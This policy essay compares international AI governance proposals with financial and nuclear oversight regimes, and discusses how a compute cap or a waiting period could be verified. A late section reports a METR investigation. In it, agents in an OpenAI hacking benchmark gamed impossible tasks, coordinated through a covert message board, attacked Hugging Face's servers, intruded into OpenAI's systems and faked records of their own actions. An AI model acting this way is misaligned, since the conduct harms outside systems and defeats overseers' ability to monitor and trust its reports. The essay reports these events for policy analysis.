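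Signatories must also comply strictly with safety standards that their national authorities have set or recognised, so a developer in a country with no such standards has nothing to comply with. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the version on the Canadian prime minister's website omits it. None of the three describes a verification procedure.

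The Paris text is much weaker than the Basel Committee's charter because it sets no deadlines and provides for no peer reviews. Supporters could fairly reply that the Basel Committee started with less and expanded its role over time. However, the committee took 14 years from its founding to produce Basel I, and almost 40 to conduct its first peer reviews of members' rules.

### A body that certifies countries

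Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a stricter arrangement. They would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries, in five steps:

1. Regulators and the IAIO agree on minimum standards for developers, data centres and the regulators themselves.
2. Each country puts the standards into national law. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a developer needs one licence for itself and another for each model above a set amount of training compute, and large data centres need licences too.
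3. The national regulator enforces the law. Developers tell it about a training run in advance, including which hardware they will use, and it can check that the run took place there. Data centres account for the chips they buy and turn away unlicensed customers.
4. The IAIO examines the country's laws and its regulator's ability to enforce them, and then grants or refuses a certificate.
5. Certified countries refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop selling those countries advanced chips.

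The fourth step covers enforcement as well as the text of the law. Trager and colleagues compare it to the FATF's effectiveness ratings. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its developers directly, but the country would still have to impose any penalties.

The trade restrictions give countries a reason to get certified. Trager and colleagues cite research showing that treaties with a trade component are much more likely than others to achieve their aims. They also suggest certifying only countries that impose the restrictions. Normally, a country that punishes a rule-breaker bears a cost and hopes that others will do the same. Under the proposal, a country that kept trading with a rule-breaker would risk losing its own certificate.

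Countries could also leave the arrangement one after another. Suppose a country exports $40 billion worth of AI products a year to certified countries, and meeting the standards would cost its companies $15 billion. It gains by joining. If a single market that buys $30 billion of those exports then leaves the scheme, only $10 billion is still at stake, and the country has a reason to leave too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade.

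The United States has no licensing law for AI developers, so the IAIO could not certify it today, and the other members would have to ban products built on American AI or suspend their own rule. They could postpone this choice by copying IOSCO's Appendix B, which listed regulators that had committed to seeking missing powers, and treating the United States as a candidate for a few years. If Congress did not act in that time, they would face the same choice again. The ban would also be hard to apply, because customs officers can't tell which model wrote the software in a car.

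### Trade secrets and military projects

The certifier would appeal to governments with leading developers mainly because foreigners would never need to inspect those companies. Trager and colleagues describe national regulators as a "firewall" between companies and the international body. They think that if international staff examined the most advanced companies, technical secrets would probably leak to other countries, because a proper safety check requires access to details of how the systems work.

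The firewall does not protect everything. Suppose members have capped training at 10^27 operations, and an American developer then finds a method that achieves the same capability with a tenth of the compute. To keep the limit as strict, the IAIO should lower it to 10^26, but it can do so only if the American regulator reveals that the method exists, which would tell rivals there is something worth finding or stealing. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country could recommend a new standard without giving its reasons. They concede that this would be less persuasive, and rivals might well suspect that the country just wanted to hold them back.

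The plan covers only civilian AI and exempts systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues argue that private companies do most frontier development, that arms control would be slower, and that civilian rules would be a useful trial. This was a reasonable start in 2023, when governments would probably not have discussed anything wider. But the exemption is a serious gap for a cap on compute or a waiting period, because a government could move a training run into a defence programme and stay certified.

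### How aviation audits work

Trager and colleagues take much of their design from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets standards in areas such as pilot licensing and aircraft maintenance. ICAO audits national aviation authorities rather than licensing pilots or inspecting airlines itself. Its auditors examine each authority's laws, how it grants licences and whether it gets safety problems fixed. They can record a "significant safety concern" if the authority seems unable to oversee its airlines or airports properly.

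Other countries then decide whether to act. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards, and can bar a country's airlines if its authority falls short. Mexico failed this assessment in May 2021. Its airlines kept their existing American flights but could not add new ones until September 2023, after Mexico's congress amended the aviation law. ICAO also helps countries meet its standards. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, its staff and experts from four countries trained local officials, and the country resolved the concern.

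Aviation is good evidence that governments will let an international body judge their regulators. Governments founded ICAO by a treaty of December 1944 but accepted compulsory safety audits only in 1999. The FAA had begun its own assessments seven years earlier, so the country with the largest market acted first, as with Basel I.

It is harder to tell how much the audits improved safety. Trager and colleagues point out that airline accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried far more passengers. Better engines, radar and training must explain much of this decline, and compulsory audits existed for only the last 20 of those 75 years.

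An audit of the regulator can also miss a fault in what the regulator approves. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and foreign authorities largely relied on its judgement. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China, the EU and others grounded the plane before the FAA did. They could do so because a country can refuse to let a plane land. Refusing a foreign AI model gives a country less protection, since people abroad can still use the model against it.

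### The September call for an international institution

On 21 September 2026, seven weeks before the Paris meeting, a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission also signed. A 21st country had joined by the next day, when the Dutch government published the text. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline.

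The leaders asked companies to accept compulsory tests before release, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

Stanciuc's article describes this as a body that would verify compliance, but the leaders' wording is looser. An institution that enables verification might employ inspectors, or it might equally give national regulators common methods and leave the checking to them. The second design would be closer to the IAIO or even to NAAIMES. The vague wording probably helped to attract signatures. None of the 21 countries is home to the companies that train the most capable models, so the signatories were mostly proposing checks on other countries' developers.

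About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower request on 13 October. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they wanted an international body to oversee how developers contain models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a voluntary accord with the White House that had no formal means of enforcement. Google and Meta signed that accord but did not sign in Paris, which suggests that American companies will not automatically accept an international version of rules they accept at home.

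### A treaty with inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, has published a draft treaty that shows what a full inspectorate might involve. The treaty appears in its 2025 report *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, and is meant for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. These limits are far stricter than those discussed so far, since the EU's heaviest duties begin at 10^25.

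Members would declare their AI chips, just as states declare nuclear material to the IAEA. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. This low threshold follows from the cap. At 10^15 operations a second each, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a hidden cluster of that size would pose little danger in the short run. Inspectors could also visit undeclared sites on suspicion. Penalties would range from trade sanctions to force as a last resort.

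Independence is the best reason to want an international inspectorate. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's work to a lift company's regular inspections, and said a notice that the owner of the house had checked the lift might not be as credible. A government with a leading AI developer is in the owner's position. It gets tax revenue and military advantage from the company it supervises, and its rivals know this. The IAEA caught North Korea's false declaration because its inspectors took their own samples.

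Trager and colleagues nevertheless reject the IAEA as a model. Its treaty inspections leave out the nuclear powers, whereas AI inspectors would have to start with the strongest states. The nuclear powers also shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other states, but the leading states in AI are each other's main rivals. Breaches would go to the UN Security Council, where the process is slow and highly political. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues meets the first objection by binding the United States and China from the start, though they admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

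Trade secrets may be a smaller obstacle than they seem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit private chemical plants in the United States, Russia and China, and companies can hide equipment irrelevant to the inspection. Technical methods might similarly limit what AI inspectors see. But when the United States joined the convention, Congress let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the Senate barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. An administration reluctant to let British testers see a model first would probably demand at least as much. Military facilities would be harder still to inspect, and the draft treaty could not exempt them without defeating its purpose.

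A treaty also takes time, though how much varies widely. Representatives of 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in little more than a month in 1944. The IAEA opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, while the chemical weapons treaty took more than a decade to negotiate. Even the IAEA's pace would be slow for AI, since ChatGPT had not yet come out four years before the September call.

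### Where the Manchester Compact falls

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for an agreement of its own. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that London intended to take international AI standards to the G20. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to deepen their cooperation on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Norway's prime minister had headed the list of signatories of the September call. At the end of the month Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the British plan the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

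| Design | Who checks whom | Access | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geotechnology Stability Board, if run like the FSB | Members review one another | What governments and companies provide | Criticism from other members |
| Paris Declaration | National authorities and outside testers check developers | What national law requires or developers allow | None agreed |
| Trager and colleagues' certifier | An international body checks national regulators | Laws and evidence of enforcement; developers only at their government's request | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
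| September call | Undecided | Undecided | States meet when a model crosses a threshold |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | International inspectors check states and data centres | Declared sites, and others on suspicion | Sanctions, or force as a last resort |
| Manchester Compact | "Independent checks" by bodies not yet named | Undecided | Undecided |

For now the Compact is a network proposal, because Burnham has described subjects for governments to agree on but has not proposed a treaty or a new body with its own powers. Whether it becomes stronger depends on what "independent checks" means. The Compact will add little to the Paris Declaration if each country may appoint its own checker. If officials from other countries also review how well those checkers work, it will be close to the certifier proposal, though without the trade restrictions.

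The plan's main strength is its choice of forum. All six AI powers that Stanciuc lists as missing from the September call belong to the G20, so Burnham can negotiate with both Washington and Beijing there. The G20 has also gone further than a declaration before, with the FSB, whose members promised within a year of its creation to undergo regular reviews.

But the leaders who created the FSB were in the middle of a financial crisis that had already cost their countries enormous sums. The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China can insist on weaker wording or refuse to sign. Burnham may therefore have to choose between a text with real reviews, which one of them rejects, and a vaguer text that both accept.

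## What the cases share, and how a limit on frontier AI differs

Whether Burnham should insist on real reviews depends partly on what reviews have achieved elsewhere. The table compares the six financial cases with NAAIMES.

| Case | Precise standard? | Do members hold powers? | What a foreign reviewer sees | What follows a bad result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | Yes, capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets | Yes, though Japan put its rule into law only in 1992 | No routine review | The country's banks look less safe to partners | 18 months from the US–UK proposal to the accord, then over four years to comply |
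| IOSCO memorandum | Yes, a list of legal powers | Yes, as the condition of entry | Statutes, and later whether a partner answers requests | Non-signatories lose votes and posts | Several months per applicant, over a decade for most members |
| Basel peer reviews | Yes, line by line | Yes, but some changes need a legislature | National rules and figures from selected banks | A poor public grade | About 12 months |
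| FSB reviews | Varies by reform | Mostly | What the authorities report | Recommendations | Some reforms unfinished after a decade |
| FATF evaluations | Yes for laws, less so for results | Yes, including police and prosecutors | Laws, case files and two weeks of interviews | Grey-listing | Usually a year to improve before listing |
| Basel III after 2017 | Yes | Yes | Nothing yet on the capital package | Lowest grade from 2028 if rules are missing | Nearly nine years, and no American start date |
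| NAAIMES | No agreed limit | Few do; the EU AI Office is the main exception | Test results, mostly for open-weight models | Nothing | No deadline |

### When networks got results

A precise standard and strong national powers were not enough. American regulators had both after 2017 and still left the last part of Basel III unfinished. In the cases that went better, non-compliance hurt a country without any vote to punish it. A bank outside Basel I looked riskier to other banks, a securities regulator that ignored requests could expect less help with its own cases, and banks in a grey-listed country could lose their accounts in New York. Where the only consequence was a poor grade, countries fixed what their regulators could change easily and often kept the exceptions their legislatures cared about.

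How soon others could notice a failure also mattered. A securities regulator quickly learns when a foreign colleague ignores its request, but foreign supervisors could overlook Japan's bad loans for years.

Verdier expected networks to do well where every member gains, and to weaken their standards or follow the strongest states where costs fall unevenly. The IOSCO memorandum mostly fits the first prediction, although some offshore centres signed even though they had little to gain from reciprocity. Basel I and the FATF fit the second, since both relied heavily on access to American markets.

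The later Basel record is more mixed. In 2009 Verdier argued that informal networks cannot monitor a member that relaxes its rules. Three years later the Basel Committee began monitoring its members, and they corrected most of the deviations that reviewers found. Most members have also put the costly new rules on credit risk into force without waiting for the United States. Verdier was too pessimistic about those countries, but the largest markets behaved much as he expected. The EU kept its exemption for derivatives, and Europe postponed the trading-book rules because of the American delay.

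Networks of national regulators have had the least influence over members as large as the United States and China. This is a problem for a limit on frontier AI, which would apply mainly to developers in those two countries.

### A cap on training compute

Suppose the United States, China and the members of NAAIMES agree to cap training at 10^27 operations, and each writes the cap into law. A developer in Texas declares a 93-day training run on 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. The run would use about 8 × 10^26 operations, which is below the cap. The developer then reports that the chips now answer customers' questions. In fact, they keep training the same model for another 40 days, which brings the total to about 1.15 × 10^27.

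In a network, the developer makes the declaration, the American regulator checks the data centre, and foreign reviewers examine American law and perhaps a sample of the regulator's files. If the files contain only the developer's own figures, the reviewers will find that the run complied. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Someone other than the developer has to establish what the chips were doing during those 40 days.

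The Safe AI Forum, which works on international AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* in November (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes three complementary ways to check such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Other recent work suggests how each might apply in Texas.

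Oversight relies on people with access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and the right to read internal messages and work logs. These inspectors would have a good chance of noticing 40 days of extra training, because many engineers would have to know about it. But they could also learn from those messages how the other country's models were trained.

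Proof-based methods are meant to avoid that. The Chinese scholar Dong Ting argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its data (Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). The Texan developer might use this to prove that its declared run took 8 × 10^26 operations. The proof would be valid but would not reveal the developer's breach, because nobody had asked the developer to account for its chips after the run. A useful proof would have to cover every chip for every hour, including hours spent serving customers.

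Infrastructure-based methods use instruments in or around the data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current a chip draws to check whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared. The tests included training hidden inside declared customer service, as in the Texan example, but they used an Nvidia H200 chip, not a working data centre with 100,000 chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. An inspector could later use them to check whether the traffic a developer discloses is genuine and complete.

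A foreign reviewer who can rely on instruments might need to see very little. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check, and that they withhold the weights, training data, customer data and unrelated site details. Amodo has a commercial interest, since it supplied the sensors for the H200 measurements, but the principle is sensible. In Texas, the reviewer might learn only that certain chips were training on certain dates.

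The reviewer would still have to trust whoever installed and read the meter. Scher thinks inspection bodies would probably have to be international, to avoid both lax self-policing and overreach by foreign authorities. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* says that a verifying country with its own frontier developers could be lenient with them, or use inspections to spy on rivals. It suggests that Australia, which has no such developers, could help. A network could send the readings to the American regulator and two other members at the same time. But once foreign officials have permanent instruments in a data centre and a right to visit them, the main difference from an inspectorate is who pays the officials.

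Researchers disagree about how soon verification could work, partly because they assume different amounts of access. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that governments could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others after major investment. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concluded that states could not confidently verify rules on large-scale AI without significant research progress. According to AI Frontiers, human inspectors could start now. These views conflict less than they appear to, because governments can start checks sooner if they let foreigners see more.

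Undeclared data centres are a separate problem, and the evidence on detecting them is fairly encouraging. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis showing that outsiders can detect a site with computing power equivalent to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 10^15 operations a second each, that many chips would need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations. The detection figure rests on a single analysis, though, and the paper acknowledges that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough.

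Research at small sites can also weaken the cap. Scher cites an estimate that around half the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Nobody can reliably find clusters that small, so researchers could keep improving their methods and build more capable models within the same cap. Governments would then have to lower it.

A network could contribute most by helping the United States and China verify each other's domestic enforcement, a problem that the technical work in *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open. FATF evaluators already do something similar when they ask for a country's case files and question its prosecutors. Reviewers could ask the American regulator how often it had visited the Texas site, whether it had compared the declared customer traffic with the electricity used, and what it had done about any discrepancy.

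### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes American legislation with a different kind of limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding. A company with a much stronger model would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to make future frontier models more capable, and an expert agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

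A Basel peer review takes four to six times as long as the wait Amodei recommends, and 26 times as long as the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted. The Basel Committee's timetable allows about two months for the first technical exchange between the assessors and the country alone. The process under IOSCO's enhanced memorandum is much faster, but a regulator could meet both of its seven-working-day deadlines and still give no substantive answer until the 14 days were over.

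Suppose a developer finishes a much stronger model on 1 March and must wait 90 days, until 30 May. On 20 March its engineers let the model start writing training code for the next one. A Basel-style review starting that day would publish its findings the following March. If the developer produces a much stronger model every four months, it will have started three more waiting periods by then.

Besides the problem of speed, electricity meters would be of limited use because the breach consists of what employees ask the model to do. A model answers prompts whether it is helping to test its own safeguards or to design its successor, and it might use about the same amount of electricity for both. Amodei also notes that AI companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. Whoever writes the rule would have to decide which of these jobs count as breaches.

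Someone therefore has to read code, prompts and research plans during the wait. Scher's list of 28 possible mechanisms includes full-time auditors, periodic statements signed by several employees, and AI tools that review a company's code and report only what is relevant to compliance. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside companies with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

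A home authority could use such evaluators to enforce a wait. Regulators in other countries could later examine whether the evaluators had enough access and whether the authority acted on their warnings. These reviews would help improve enforcement over several years, but a government that had held back its own developers might not accept learning of a rival's breach a year late.

Forecasts of how much a waiting period would delay AI progress suggest how much a breach could gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence,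 AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they only weakly confirm each other, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. If they are roughly right, a country that ignored the wait would gain a lead of a few months, which it could use up before a year-long review finished.

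### Ten breaches and a 95% chance of catching each

A limit on a catastrophic risk may fail because of one successful breach, however many others the authorities stop. If they catch each of n breaches independently with probability p, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − pⁿ. With ten breaches and a 95% chance of catching each, that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| Chance of catching each breach | Chance of missing at least one of 2 | Of 10 | Of 30 |
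|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 40% | 79% |
| 99% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 99.5% | 1% | 5% | 14% |

These figures assume that the breaches have nothing in common. If ten developers all hide training in the same way, inspectors may catch all of them or none. In the extreme case, the chance of missing anything falls back to 5%, but any miss would leave all ten breaches undetected.

Good detection should also reduce the number of attempts, if it comes early enough. Suppose a developer expects to gain $10 billion from a breach and has a 95% chance of being caught. If the authorities catch breaches in time to wipe out the gain, the developer's expected profit before any fine is $500 million, and a fine of about $530 million is enough to deter it. If they catch breaches a year later, after the developer has made the money, the fine has to exceed $10.5 billion. The EU's maximum fine for a company with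 a turnover of €40 billion is €1.2 billion, which is enough only in the first case.

Finance can tolerate missed breaches more easily than a limit on frontier AI can. A bank whose true capital ratio is 7% instead of 8% is less safe, but it may operate for years without failing, and a supervisor who discovers the shortfall can order it to raise capital. If it does fail, another bank may take it over, as UBS took over Credit Suisse. Since 2008 regulators have also required extra capital buffers and plans for winding up large banks. The 2008 crisis showed that this tolerance has limits, because many banks had misjudged the same risks at once. Governments could still replace much of the lost money, at enormous cost, but they could not recall a stolen AI model once people had copied it around the world, or undo an epidemic that someone started with its help.

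A limit can have a safety margin too. If governments set a compute cap well below the level they consider dangerous, the Texan developer's 15% overrun would probably do no harm in itself. The 40% figure is alarming only if a single breach could be catastrophic, and people disagree about how close current systems are to that point.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tries to build such margins into AI rules by borrowing from Basel III. National authorities would use a common reporting format without a global regulator, and riskier models would need stronger safeguards. One measure of risk multiplies a model's training compute by scores for its autonomy and reach, each between 0 and 1. A model trained with 10^27 operations, with autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of only 0.01 because it is isolated, scores 8 × 10^24. If it escapes and its reach rises to 0.5, its score rises fiftyfold.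 Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for the most capable models, so that isolation never makes them look harmless. Events at OpenAI in July 2026 suggest that setting such a minimum is wise.

### An attack that began inside a test

That month OpenAI ran a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Some of them used GPT-5.6 Sol, but what followed mainly involved an internal model. OpenAI later let outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes what they found.

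OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Some had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and while looking for ways to cheat, they noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. They turned the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face to try to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. Less than three days after the first message, they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

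A compulsory test before release would not have prevented the harm, which occurred during a test. A waiting period like Amodei's would not have applied either, since nobody was using the agents to improve a future model. The authorities could have intervened in time only if someone inside the company had been watching the experiment and had the power to stop it.

The inquiry was quick by the standards of financial reviews. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR published the report on 26 August, six weeks after the attack ended. An inquiry of that length would fit inside a 60-day wait. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry, one that also covers the causes in training,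 could take weeks or months.

The investigators saw far more than the AI institutes did in their joint tests, but on OpenAI's terms. The company chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed questions left out the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the inquiry did not cover earlier incidents in training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important, except where noted in the report. OpenAI also supplied fuller data when METR pointed out gaps. METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. It admits that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, a risk that a bank supervisor doesn't face because its statutory powers let it investigate without an invitation.

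METR also found a problem that bank examiners do not have. At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. The cases it found were small tests, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated ones. Like a bank examiner, an AI inspector must consider that employees may falsify records, but also that the model may have altered the logs. This is a good reason to have some instruments outside the model's reach.

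### Rivals, secrets and a handful of sites

Staying outside Basel I made a country's banks look less safe, but a country outside a frontier AI limit might overtake those inside. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President J. D. Vance said he did not know, and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

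NAAIMES can't give either side that confidence while China is outside it. But a separate channel is opening, as Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Amodei welcomes a hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use the talks to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. NAAIMES would be well suited to building that capacity because its members already know how to run the same test in several countries. The Lowy Institute suggests trying out power monitoring in some of Australia's 160 data centres.

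The small number of frontier developers also changes peer review. Every member of the Basel Committee has banks, so a country that grades another harshly can expect similar treatment in its own review. Kenya and Canada could review American enforcement of a compute cap, but Kenya would have no comparable developers for Americans to review. Reviewers from countries like Kenya would therefore have less reason to be lenient, but the American government might well see the arrangement as one in which only American companies gave up information.

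On the other hand, a few large sites are much easier to watch than thousands of banks. If five developers each used three very large data centres, a resident team of ten at each site would require only 150 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's staff of roughly 2,500. Either national regulators or an international body could supply that many people. This concentration would help most in enforcing a compute cap, because nobody can exceed 10^27 operations quickly without an enormous site.

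Secrecy remains harder to manage than in banking, where a leaked loan file may embarrass a bank. Stolen weights would give a rival the whole model, and full-time foreign inspectors increase that risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the largest models fill terabytes of storage, which may make unauthorised copying easier to notice. But a training method can fit in an email, and an inspector could remember it.

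Supporters of networks can fairly reply that inspectorates have missed breaches too. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme. Rights of access can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever demanded one.

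An AI inspectorate would have two advantages over visiting peers. Its staff could already be on site when a 60-day wait began, and they could report a breach without the home government's permission. Other governments would still have to impose the penalty, and *How to Catch a GPU* does not specify what it should be. Most penalties they could impose on the United States or China would also hurt their own economies.
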